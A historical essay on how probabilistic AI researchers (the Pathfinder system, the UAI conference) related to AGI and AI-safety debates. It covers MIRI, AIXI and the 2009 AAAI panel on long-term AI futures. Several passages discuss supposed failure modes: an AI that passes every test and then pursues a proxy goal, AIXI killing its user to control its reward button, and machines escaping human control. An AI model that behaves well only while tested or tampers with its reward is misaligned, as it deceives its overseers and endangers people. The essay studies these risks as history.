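The final version of Pathfinder was a Bayesian network with 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani had to supply only 13,736 of them, and the program calculated the rest. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the network with the Idiot's Bayes version on 53 difficult cases. A pathologist who was not a lymph node specialist entered what she saw under the microscope. The network's best diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 50 cases, and the simpler version's best diagnosis matched it in 47.

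The reference, however, was Nathwani's own judgment of the features she had entered. He had also supplied the probabilities, so the test measured how faithfully the network reproduced one expert's judgment. The test was designed this way because, in an earlier study that used the true disease as the standard, non-specialists' errors in reading slides had obscured the difference between the two versions. Still, the score of 50 out of 53 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

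They also tried, more unusually, to measure whether the improvement was worth having. They expressed each mistake in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. To value a missed case of Hodgkin's disease, Nathwani imagined having one and being offered a pill that would either cure him or kill him at once. He then gave the risk of death at which he would be indifferent between taking the pill and refusing it. For lesser harms, he said how much he would pay to avoid them. At his rate of $20 per micromort, someone who would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics values them at minus five micromorts. By this measure, the network was worth about $6,000 more per patient than the simpler version, and it took only about 40 more hours to build.

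### Whose goals the program used

In both papers, Heckerman and his co-authors say that the patient should be the decision maker and that the pathologist only provides information. In their example, a patient has mononucleosis with probability 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease with probability 0.1. One such patient might consider delaying treatment for Hodgkin's as bad as a 30% chance of immediate death, and needless chemotherapy as bad as a 2% chance. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 from waiting and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 from treating at once, so treatment is better. Another patient, who badly wants children, might consider needless chemotherapy as bad as a 5% chance of death because it often causes sterility. The expected loss from treating at once is then 0.045, so waiting is better.

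Collecting Nathwani's utilities alone had taken about 60 hours, and the researchers could not question every patient for hours, so they barred Pathfinder from recommending a diagnosis. They let it recommend which feature to look at next because those recommendations hardly changed when they replaced Nathwani's utilities with very crude ones.

Because Pathfinder only gave advice, its developers could remove the output that depended on utilities they didn't trust and leave the decision to a doctor and a patient. This was a sensible answer to what AI safety researchers would later call a misspecified objective, but a designer whose machine has to act on its own can't do the same.

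The work also did not lead anyone to ask about a machine with goals of its own. In the influence diagrams behind these systems, the decision and value nodes represent a person's choices and preferences, and the program does the calculations that connect them. The other nodes in Pathfinder's network describe lymph nodes. None represents Pathfinder itself, the computer it runs on or anyone's decision to switch it off, so the model had no way to express a preference about being switched off. Everitt and colleagues got their result about tampering only after adding the machine's own reward function to the diagram.

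Some UAI researchers worked on programs that act rather than advise. *Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Levitt's report on the 1988 workshop, mentions an automated planner for fighting fires and several papers on programs that use expected utility to control their own computations. But these programs had domains as narrow as Pathfinder's, and their designers chose the goals. Narrow domains were therefore probably a bigger reason than advisory roles for the researchers' distance from debates on AGI and AI safety.

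Researchers in probabilistic reasoning had seen machines outperform people at an important task and then go unused. In the 1970s, a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain was right in over 90% of cases, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians. Enthusiasm for such programs still faded, and Henrion and colleagues concluded that superior diagnostic performance is not enough to get a system accepted.

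### Applications first

The conference was still small in 1993. Parsons counted 125 submissions, about half of them accepted, and 151 attendees from 16 countries. A panel on applications generally agreed that the need to build applications should drive theory, and that researchers should not develop theories merely to publish interesting papers. Some participants added that theory can make new applications possible.

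Most of the papers were still theoretical, so to some extent people endorsed this norm without following it. A talk on ultraintelligent machines would have violated it, but nothing in Parsons's account suggests that anyone had such talks in mind. The norm was aimed at the community's own theorists, which makes it a poor example of Gieryn's boundary work, even if it had a similar effect.

Levitt had expressed a related view in 1988. He thought the merits of a method depended so much on the problem that it was difficult to say anything both meaningful and general about uncertainty in AI. This is fairly direct evidence for the explanation based on intellectual commitments, because someone who doubts that one can generalise about methods for handling uncertainty is unlikely to want to generalise about intelligence.

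The dispute behind the conference's founding gave these researchers another reason to stay close to applications. Mainstream opinion had held that probability was impractical, and Heckerman and Nathwani presented their evaluation as an answer to that debate. This motive is documented, but it is only an inference that people who had worked so hard to be taken seriously would avoid a subject that might make them look foolish.

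### Money, labels and scores

The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes this to their specialised hardware, which could not compete with cheap desktop computers. According to the archived encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and the US Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new spending on AI in 1988. The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes a government-funded bubble followed by a two-decade slump.

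The UAI community did rather well in these years. Its workshop outgrew its format in 1988. That year the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began to sell Intellipath, a commercial version of Pathfinder that ran on ordinary MS-DOS computers, and about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992. The slump thus favored the modest, cheap and useful programs that these researchers already made. They may have concluded that grand claims had cost the rest of the field its funding, but Heckerman, Henrion and their co-authors do not give this as a reason for their choice of topics. Henrion and colleagues say only that they were writing about expert systems and that autonomous agents were "beyond the scope of this article".

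*Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), also by Haigh, says in its abstract that until recently people would have grouped neural networks with machine learning or big data instead of AI. This shows that the label "AI" had narrowed, but doesn't explain why. A researcher embarrassed by AI and one who simply felt more like a statistician would both have written "machine learning" on a grant application. Embarrassment is also a weak explanation for UAI in particular, because its members kept "artificial intelligence" in the name. Levitt recalled, in a comment on *Funny AI history fact*, that they incorporated as a society under that name in 1988, in the middle of the slump.

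The evidence about funders is mostly circumstantial. The National Cancer Institute and the National Library of Medicine paid for the Pathfinder evaluation, which had a clear practical benefit. Funders had once supported speculative work too. In the late 1950s Ray Solomonoff's employer, Calvin Mooers, won a government contract after proposing "a program of purely speculative thinking" on machines that learn from examples. Grace Solomonoff writes that her husband had government funding for a few years and never again, although his own firm later received some technology grants. One career can't show what funders generally preferred, but it fits the idea that open-ended work on machine intelligence had become harder to fund.

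Statistical machine learning gave researchers another incentive to work on problems with measurable results. By 1993 there was a lot of interest in building networks from raw data instead of from interviews with experts, and two of the three prize-winning student papers at UAI were on that subject. Neufeld (1997), in *Directions in uncertainty reasoning*, describes a community that had moved from philosophical disputes about the nature of uncertainty to statistical methods. If a new program gets 92% right on unseen data where the previous one got 91%, other researchers can check the improvement, but they have no such test for a paper about machines forty years in the future. Students would have had reason to avoid writing such a paper even if nobody disapproved of it.

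Scoring by accuracy also counts every error the same, so researchers don't have to ask whose utilities to use, a question Pathfinder's designers had taken seriously. Pathfinder's improvement from 47 to 50 correct cases looks small, and it took 60 hours of questions about death and antibiotics to find that it was worth $6,000 a patient. Benchmarks made it easier to do good work without considering what people want. They may also have discouraged interest in AI risk, but this is an inference, and no participant quoted here gave it as a motive.

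### What was peculiar to this community

Most of these incentives applied to all of AI, so they cannot explain much about UAI in particular. Builders of rule-based expert systems also worked on bounded domains and gave advice to people, but they copied the judgments of experts. Heckerman and colleagues wanted to correct those judgments, and they counted departures from probability and expected utility as mistakes even when an expert made them. So the UAI community had a standard of reasoning that people do not meet but a machine might, and it used this standard to diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes.

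Other researchers kept pursuing generality. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tried to write down common sense as logical rules and had accumulated 24.5 million of them by 2017, but IEEE Spectrum judged it nowhere near general intelligence. Artificial life, which set out to study life by simulating it, had comparably broad ambitions but fizzled as an overarching discipline, according to Communications of the ACM. A probabilist in the 1990s would have seen broad programmes stall while narrow ones produced working software. This was decent evidence for staying narrow, but much weaker evidence about whether general machines would eventually arrive or be safe.

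The probabilists' ambitions were for their method. Neufeld wrote that one could easily view uncertain reasoning as the foundation of AI rather than one of its branches. At Dartmouth College's 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the field, Charniak told the audience that "Statistics has taken over natural language processing because it works." Ray Solomonoff also attended, and the college newspaper reported that he often thought about a possible dark side of technology, which could make weapons easier to produce.

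## The Singularity Institute and the AGI conferences, 2000 to 2014

The people who worried most publicly about superhuman machines in the 2000s were also Bayesians. The Singularity Institute, which had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by 2013, treated Bayes' rule as the standard of good reasoning for both people and machines. Yudkowsky, its leading researcher, drew on Pearl's causal diagrams, and in 2014 the institute published Nate Soares's report *Tiling Agents in Causal Graphs*. Yet its publication list includes no papers at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) before 2016.

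### An argument about statistical guarantees

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, met three sympathetic critics: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt suggests that Yudkowsky should be more optimistic about statistics, and Yudkowsky replies that he is a Bayesian.

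They disagreed about how much testing can prove. Yudkowsky accepted that if 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel have gone well, the next has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of going badly. But he thought that once a machine becomes far more capable, its behavior is no longer a draw from the same barrel. For example, an AI might make people happy because, for now, that is its only way to make them smile. It would pass every test, then switch to manufacturing smiling faces directly once it learned how.

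Steinhardt and Amodei found this sort of failure implausible, according to the summary MIRI (2014) published with the transcript. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, and that a system too brittle to cope with change would never become generally intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the machine need not be wrong about anything. It might understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, while its programmers were mistaken about what it was pursuing. He argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but would not correct the machine's goal.

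This answers the point about brittleness. It doesn't show how often training would produce such a goal, and neither side had evidence on that.

The same conversation shows how far Yudkowsky was from the machine learning of the time. He thought that neural networks had "lost", except for a newer kind whose internals seemed easier to inspect. Steinhardt told him that neural networks were attracting the most interest in machine learning. Steinhardt was right, and very large neural networks now dominate AI.

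### Where the institute published

The list that MIRI maintains has 70 entries for 2001 to 2014. Sorted by where each one ended up, they come to:

| Outlet | Entries |
|---|---|
| The institute's own working papers, reports, notes and drafts | 32 |
| Journals | 10 |
| Conferences on computing and philosophy | 9 |
| Chapters in edited volumes | 8 |
| AGI conferences | 5 |
| Preprints only | 3 |
| Other conferences and workshops | 3 |

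None of the 70 appeared at UAI or at a main machine learning conference. The journals that published them included *Topoi*, *Global Policy* and the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, which probabilists had little reason to read.

The list also leaves out blog posts, where much of the discussion took place. In late 2008, for example, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a machine could improve itself very quickly. The institute later collected the posts as a book. By one count from inside the community, the institute's researchers and associates had only five peer-reviewed publications from 2000 to 2011. The forum thread *Three new papers on AI risk* listed eight more for 2012, though publishing delays pushed many of those into 2013.

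*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), one of the longer reports, is an example of what a reviewer would have had to assess. Good had not argued that each improvement in a machine would make the next one reasonably quick, and the report addressed this gap. It compared successive improvements to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile, which depends on how many further neutrons each neutron produces. If each unit of improvement leads to k further units and k is below 1, the total is 1 / (1 − k) times the original improvement. A k of 0.9 therefore multiplies the original improvement by ten, and then progress stops. If k is above 1, progress continues until something else limits it.

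Yudkowsky discussed evidence from human evolution, economic growth and computer chess, and concluded that machines could probably do much better than k = 1. He described this reasoning as informal, and presented the report as an open problem plus a proposal for making the rival positions precise enough to test. The report is a better treatment of the question than Good's, but it had no theorem or experiment, and a referee for a technical conference would still have looked for one.

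### The institute's reasons

Muehlhauser said in 2013 that the institute had spent most of its history on strategy, community building and training in rationality. It made technical research its focus only at the start of that year, which partly explains its thin technical record before then.

Yudkowsky also had little hope of persuading other AI projects. He thought civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so the institute should "just go do it" and gather people to do the research. Muehlhauser added that participants in the institute's workshops could work all day on mathematics very close to the problem and produce nothing useful unless they kept asking how an AI would use the result. Secrecy was also a concern, because most of the knowledge needed to build a safe general machine would be knowledge of how to build a general machine at all.

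The institute replied more generally that academic incentives would not have rewarded the work. In 2011 Yudkowsky said that researchers who work on important problems do not have an 80% chance of another publication within three months. He thought researchers rule out such problems before properly considering them, and choose among topics that will keep their careers on track and not embarrass them.

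Steinhardt's account supports part of this. In a second conversation, which MIRI (2014) also published, he described researchers who could prove that a program meets a formal requirement. He said they knew that turning what people want into a formal requirement was harder, and would have been delighted to see progress on it. But "people tend to work on what they can evaluate," he said, and few of them worked on this problem because they saw no good approach to it.

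This obstacle was milder than embarrassment, and the institute tried to remove it by giving people something they could evaluate. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent proof system of reasonable strength cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. A machine that requires proof before it modifies itself therefore has trouble proving that it can rely on a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky thought this problem might turn out to be no obstacle to real AI, but he promoted it because it was defined precisely enough for other people to start working on it. He estimated that stating the problem had been about half of the work. Visitors, including Steinhardt, got the impression that the institute considered it central.

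So incentives shaped the research agenda even at a nonprofit outside academia. It is harder to say whether journals and conferences would have rejected the work. Many rejected submissions would be better evidence of this than a general account of how academics choose their problems.

### A conference for general intelligence, and AIXI

The AGI conferences, held since 2008, were for people who openly wanted to build general intelligence. In his course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter describes the goal of AGI research as building general-purpose superintelligences, not software for specific problems. The 1993 UAI panel had taken nearly the opposite view, that applications should drive theory.

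Probability was as divisive here as it had been in mainstream AI in 1984. On one side was AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which combines Solomonoff's predictions with expected utility. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, imagines an agent that acts and observes in turn. At step k it takes an action aₖ and receives xₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. The last step is m. The agent does not know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every program q that could be generating its experience. With slightly simplified notation, AIXI chooses

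aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [ rₖ + … + rₘ ] × ξ

ξ = Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and the second sum runs over all programs that would answer the actions a₁ … aₘ with exactly the experiences x₁ … xₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. ξ is the weight of one complete history, past and imagined future. A program whose output doesn't match what the agent has already seen drops out of the sum, which has the same effect as Bayes' rule. Shorter programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff's theory. The square bracket adds up the future rewards. Each Σ averages over what the world might do, and each max is there because the agent is assumed to make the best choice at that step. "Arg max" selects the action with the highest resulting value.

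This makes the agent explore without a separate rule for curiosity. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the surviving programs assign a probability of 0.2 to its always giving 1. With one step left, the first lever is better, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.2. With 100 steps left, the agent can try the second lever once and then keep whichever is better. The expected total reward is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 99 × 0.5 = 59.6, compared with 50 for never trying the second lever. Exploring has the higher expected reward whenever more than four steps remain.

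AIXI is optimal on average over all computable worlds, with more weight on simpler ones, but not in each world. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the first action leads irrevocably to heaven or hell, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. Any agent that starts out not knowing which world it is in will do terribly in one of them.

No computer can run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and some of them run forever without producing the next output. No general procedure can identify all of these in advance, so nobody can fully determine which programs belong in the sum. Hutter's bounded version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each a time limit of t, but its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, the equivalent of about a dozen typed characters, that is roughly 10³⁰ × t.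 A cruder approximation did learn noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

Hutter assumed that people would supply AIXI's rewards, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong." The safety researcher Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that AIXI would kill its user to hold down its own reward button, an incentive to tamper that Everitt and colleagues later drew as a diagram. Yudkowsky also said that people who admired the model rarely asked how it could fail. Another problem is that AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers can contain it. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers later built a version that avoids this problem, although it still assumes unlimited computation.

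*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, acknowledges that this theory has arguably not been a main driver of modern AI. But it adds that training a huge model to predict text can be regarded as a limited approximation of universal prediction.

### Wang's objection and a Bayesian reply

Pei Wang, another AGI researcher, argued that Bayesian methods cannot revise their own background assumptions. Before a Bayesian program sees any evidence, somebody has chosen its hypotheses, their prior probabilities and the dependences among them. Call all of this K. Every probability that the program calculates is then conditional on K:

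P(H | E, K) = P(E | H, K) × P(H | K) / P(E | K)

New evidence can replace E, but every term is conditioned on K, so nothing the program observes can count against K. In the extreme case, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the program observes.

Charniak's network makes an assumption of this kind, because it has no arrow between the family's outings and the dog's bowel trouble. Suppose the family leaves the dog with a neighbour who feeds it sausages. The man could watch the dog fall ill after one outing after another, and his network would still put the probability of illness at 0.01 the next time the family went out. A person would soon drop the assumption, but applying Bayes' rule inside the network can never remove it.

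A Bayesian can reply that the man should have made the assumption one of his hypotheses. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.99 to the original network and 0.01 to a rival in which an outing raises the chance of illness from 0.01 to 0.2. The family then goes out ten times, and the dog falls ill on four of them. This result is (0.2 / 0.01)⁴ × (0.8 / 0.99)⁶, or about 44,600, times as probable under the rival as under the original. Ordinary updating therefore raises the probability of the rival, which includes the missing arrow, from 0.01 to 0.998.

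The reply works for any assumption the programmer thought to doubt. Wang can answer that the two networks and their priors form a new K, and that the man is no better off if the truth lies outside both networks. Adding more hypotheses only produces another K with the same problem.

AIXI takes the reply to its limit by including every computable world. This leaves only two assumptions in K, that the world is computable and that simplicity is measured on some particular universal computer. Even these can matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a badly chosen universal prior can stop AIXI from ever settling on the best actions. Extra exploration can fix this. The institute also knew that such assumptions could cause problems. Muehlhauser recalled Yudkowsky's warning that a machine with Solomonoff's method built in could never represent certain hypotheses that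 might be true.

Wang is right to the extent that any real Bayesian program has to leave out most hypotheses, since AIXI cannot be run. But this is much less clearly a fault of Bayesianism in particular. A program that could rewrite any of its assumptions would still need a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep, and one could raise the same objection to that rule.

### People who crossed over

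Hutter had an ordinary academic career. He worked at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, and then at the Australian National University, where he taught universal AI as a computer science course with an exam. His book on the subject came out with Springer, a large scientific publisher. Shane Legg wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Lugano. He and Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence based on an agent's expected reward across all computable worlds. Both now work at Google DeepMind. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known researcher on neural networks, helped edit the proceedings of the 2011 AGI conference.

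These careers are evidence against the idea that general intelligence was itself a forbidden subject. Hutter's claims were as ambitious as any from the Singularity Institute, since he believed he had defined the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But he also supplied definitions and proofs and said where he had only a conjecture, so a reviewer who disliked the project could still check the mathematics. Hutter did not write mainly about the dangers of AI, however, so his career is weaker evidence of how the profession would have treated someone who did.

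### How much the institute added to the distance

Outsiders who took the problem seriously had trouble judging the institute. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a record of a phone call and emails, Karnofsky says he is struggling to evaluate its team and sees few technical credentials or accomplishments. He suggested that people with real insight into general intelligence should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition. Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, compared this to demanding that the cure for a terminal disease also have another use.

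Tallinn's analogy explains why the institute would not want to spend its time on speech recognition, but it doesn't help an outsider judge whether the doctors are any good. Tallinn thought the institute's most important contribution, by far, had been to point out the problem.

Tone was also a problem. In 2013 Yudkowsky said that people who proposed designs for safe AI almost never attacked their own ideas, as experts in computer security do. Steinhardt replied that his adviser yelled at him when he failed to do this, so academics evidently did care about it. He also thought that Yudkowsky was judging other people's ability by whether they agreed with him. A few months later he told Muehlhauser that Yudkowsky's writing was better at evangelising than at being clear and concise, and that some of the first things he saw on the institute's website were claims he disagreed with. He thought one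 could argue for safety research without those claims, by pointing out that people were relying more and more on badly engineered software.

Muehlhauser had already drafted a paper along those lines. He said some people were not excited by the approach because they expected it to attract work of very little value.

In Muehlhauser's own experience, though, most of the researchers he approached had never studied the arguments. One would say that human-level AI was 300 years away, then admit, when asked about the growth in the number of researchers, to never having thought about it. Steinhardt defended them on the grounds that long-range forecasts have a terrible record and that a researcher can work on the next problem without one. If Muehlhauser's description is accurate, the institute's style cannot have put these researchers off, because they hadn't read enough of its work. Alexander Kruel's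 interviews are a better test of that description than one director's recollections.

The Singularity Institute can't have created the separation, because it was founded in 2000 and the habits that kept UAI researchers on bounded, practical problems were in place by 1993. It probably prolonged the separation, though, by publishing so little in a form that curious probabilists were used to judging. After the institute turned to technical work, its research reached better venues fairly quickly, with a paper at an AAAI workshop in 2014 and papers at UAI in 2016. By then the subject had also gained funding and famous supporters, so the turn to technical work may not be the only reason.

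## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008 to 2009

Eric Horvitz, a probabilist who had helped build Pathfinder, was president of AAAI (by then renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) in 2008 and 2009. As president, he asked leading AI researchers whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, a question the Singularity Institute had already been asking from outside the profession.

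His reasons had a lot to do with public concern. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that computer scientists would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He added that "technologists are replacing religion" and that their ideas had something in common with the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will rise to heaven.

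### The members

AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. It asked them to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control. It traced these concerns to Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who wrote that smarter-than-human machines would end the human era.

The members split into three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the one on the pace of progress and the control of machines. Milind Tambe chaired one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz one on ethics and law. The members began meeting by phone in mid-2008, according to the New Scientist article *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009). After months of calls and emails, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference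 centre where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

At least eight of the 25 had published at UAI. This count uses RankDBLP's paper lists for only the 2000, 2001 and 2007 conferences, so adding other years could only raise it.

| Panel member | UAI papers in 2000 | In 2001 | In 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craig Boutilier | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Eric Horvitz | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Wellman | 2 | 0 | 1 |
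| Andrew Ng | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bart Selman | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Greg Cooper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sebastian Thrun | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom Dietterich | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All eight went to Asilomar. Boutilier had also co-edited the proceedings for 2000. His 2007 paper was about how to find out people's utilities, which had taken Pathfinder's designers about 60 hours with one expert. The panel did not include Stuart Russell or anyone from the Singularity Institute.

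Horvitz and Selman reported the panel's results without attributing opinions to individuals. The results are therefore evidence about the views of leading AI researchers as a group, in which probabilists were well represented.

### The interim findings

In August 2009, the chairs published a short interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It describes overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

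The same subgroup saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds, so that researchers could judge how likely and how risky each was. Yudkowsky proposed similar work four years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

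The other two subgroups dealt with more immediate matters. They discussed who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, and how it affects people when a machine appears to care about them. They also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to learn about individuals over a long period and then act against them in secret. The New York Times reported a related worry, that a criminal might use a speech synthesiser to pass as a human being. The panel raised this concern years before voice-cloning fraud became common.

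### The missing reasons

Horvitz and Selman give hardly any reasons for the scepticism. They mention the "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" as something to share with the public, but don't say what it is. They come closest to an argument when they compare AI's situation with that of the biologists in 1975. The biologists had faced sudden advances and halted some experiments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own researchers found rather disappointing.

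According to Campbell's article, most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future because no existing project could lead to systems capable of improving themselves. Dietterich, of Oregon State University, added that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", programs good at one narrow task.

This argument was reasonable for the next few years but had little bearing on the next thirty. By 2026 it no longer held, because AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building better ones, though still under human direction.

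Horvitz said in an interview that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. He was right that a kite would not, but the analogy offers little reassurance if engineers are doing the work. The Wright brothers tested their steering on a kite in 1899, and the first 747 flew in 1969.

The members' own forecasts make their comfort harder to understand. Campbell reports that they unanimously agreed human-level AI was possible in principle, and that their estimates of how long it might take ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. If only one of the 25 members gave the shortest estimate, a reader who trusted them all equally would put the chance of human-level AI by 2029 at 4%. If such machines had a one in ten chance of escaping control and killing everyone, each person's risk would be 0.4%, or 4,000 micromorts.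 By comparison, Pathfinder's designers had counted two weeks of needless antibiotics as five micromorts.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a sceptic could put it far lower. It is also unclear what research in 2009 could have done about the risk. But a panel with so many experts in decision-making under uncertainty could have offered at least a rough number. "Low" might mean one in a hundred or one in a billion, which call for very different responses.

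A longer report might have supplied the reasons. The New York Times expected one later in 2009, and the chairs wrote in their interim report that it had "not yet been issued". *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), a reprint in a book on the singularity, still had that sentence in its abstract. AAAI still posts only the chairs' report and the slides from a briefing for the 2008–2009 panel, so the final version seems never to have appeared.

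### McAllester's dissent

After the interim report came out, someone emailed McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, to ask whether there had been progress in sharing the rationale. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he himself would not rule out an "AI chain reaction" within a few decades and was working as hard as he could to bring one about.

*The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes a conversation that July in which McAllester explained the term to the blogger. McAllester expected two milestones. The first was that people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second was the chain reaction, in which a computer turns itself into a better computer, then repeats the process. He thought machines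 would need this second step before they could do everything people can do. He wouldn't commit to a date, but he said it could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

Chatbots based on large language models reached his first milestone in the early 2020s. The second has been reached only in part, because people still decide what the next system should be. His forecast has still held up much better than the panel's reassurance.

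McAllester also saw the danger. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him telling a newspaper that machines able to design better versions of themselves would pose an "incredibly dangerous scenario". On his blog, he recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, had told him how he usually answered people who asked when human-level AI would arrive: between five and five hundred years. McAllester concluded that it was prudent to think about "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI with goals that are good for people. He expected early general systems to be too weak to do much harm, which would let researchers experiment on them before dangerous ones arrived.

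McCarthy's range is about as wide as the panel's. McAllester saw such uncertainty as a reason to start work on safety, while his colleagues saw it as a reason to reassure the public. They may therefore have disagreed less about forecasts than about what to do when nobody can make them.

Readers of the interim report could not have guessed that the chair of the subgroup disagreed with its best-known conclusion. The public had little chance to hear it from him either. When the panel presented its work at a big AI conference in July 2009, the programme, in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), listed the two chairs and six other members. Tambe and Waltz, who chaired the other subgroups, were among the six, but McAllester was not. (He may simply have been busy that week.)

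Horvitz's own view was less settled than the report suggests. When an interviewer asked whether he thought the singularity was ridiculous, he said no. He said there had been a mix of views and that he had "mixed feelings" himself.

### Boundary work or a fair summary

If the report was boundary work in Gieryn's sense, its writers should have objected to the speakers or the genre instead of the argument.

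In the panel's report, Horvitz and Selman attribute worries about AI to lay people, futurists, science-fiction writers, and "popular novels and movies". The two writers they name as sources of these worries are Isaac Asimov, a novelist, and Ray Kurzweil, a technologist who expected the singularity to be wonderful. They say that members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but they never mention I. J. Good, although AAAI had named him in the panel's brief and identified him as a statistician. Leaving out the one author with first-rate credentials in probability made the intelligence explosion look more like fiction than it was.

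The chairs also had the kind of motive Gieryn described. They were writing for a public they thought was becoming anxious, and Horvitz later worried openly that such anxiety might slow or stop important research. Similarly, Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times in 2009 that scientists should talk to the public before the two sides became entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food.

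But boundary work does not explain everything the panel did. The panel spent months discussing the subject, put a believer in charge of the relevant subgroup, and called for research on it. People who only want to keep a subject out of their science don't usually do that. The panel also accepted responsibility for near-term harms, while the National Academy of Sciences panel in Gieryn's example had done nearly the opposite by separating university research from its military uses.

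The meeting made some members more worried, though about other things. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that he arrived very optimistic and thinking Kurzweil was far off in his predictions. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

"Overall skepticism" was probably an accurate description of the members' opinion, and an expert could reasonably hold that opinion in 2009. The advice to reassure the public is much harder to defend, because it required confidence that the members' own forecasts did not support, and nobody gave the promised reasons for it.

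Itamar Arel made a related complaint in a commentary printed with the 2012 version of the report. He said the report reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, which had confined researchers to a narrow interpretation of AI. He thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon and gave deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as an example of promising work. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

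### Selman's change of mind

Selman later wrote in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the general sentiment in 2009 had been that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. Panel members felt that the warnings, which had come from outside AI, were too alarmist. According to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers thought differently five years later because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

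The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally started to work. For fifty years, researchers had built programs for planning, reasoning and decision-making, assuming that somebody else would supply the input. Stanley, a self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, "drove around 'blind'", as Selman put it. Once neural networks could recognise what was in a picture or a recording, the older methods had input to work with. He noted that researchers had not predicted this advance, and that many had moved away from neural networks.

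This is good evidence for the explanation that researchers had judged soundly on what they knew. Selman named an obstacle that was real in 2009, and he changed his mind when it was overcome. But he also said that the source of the warnings had mattered, and he was not quite right about who had given them. Good and Solomonoff had worked on the foundations of the field, and McAllester had attended the panel's meeting.

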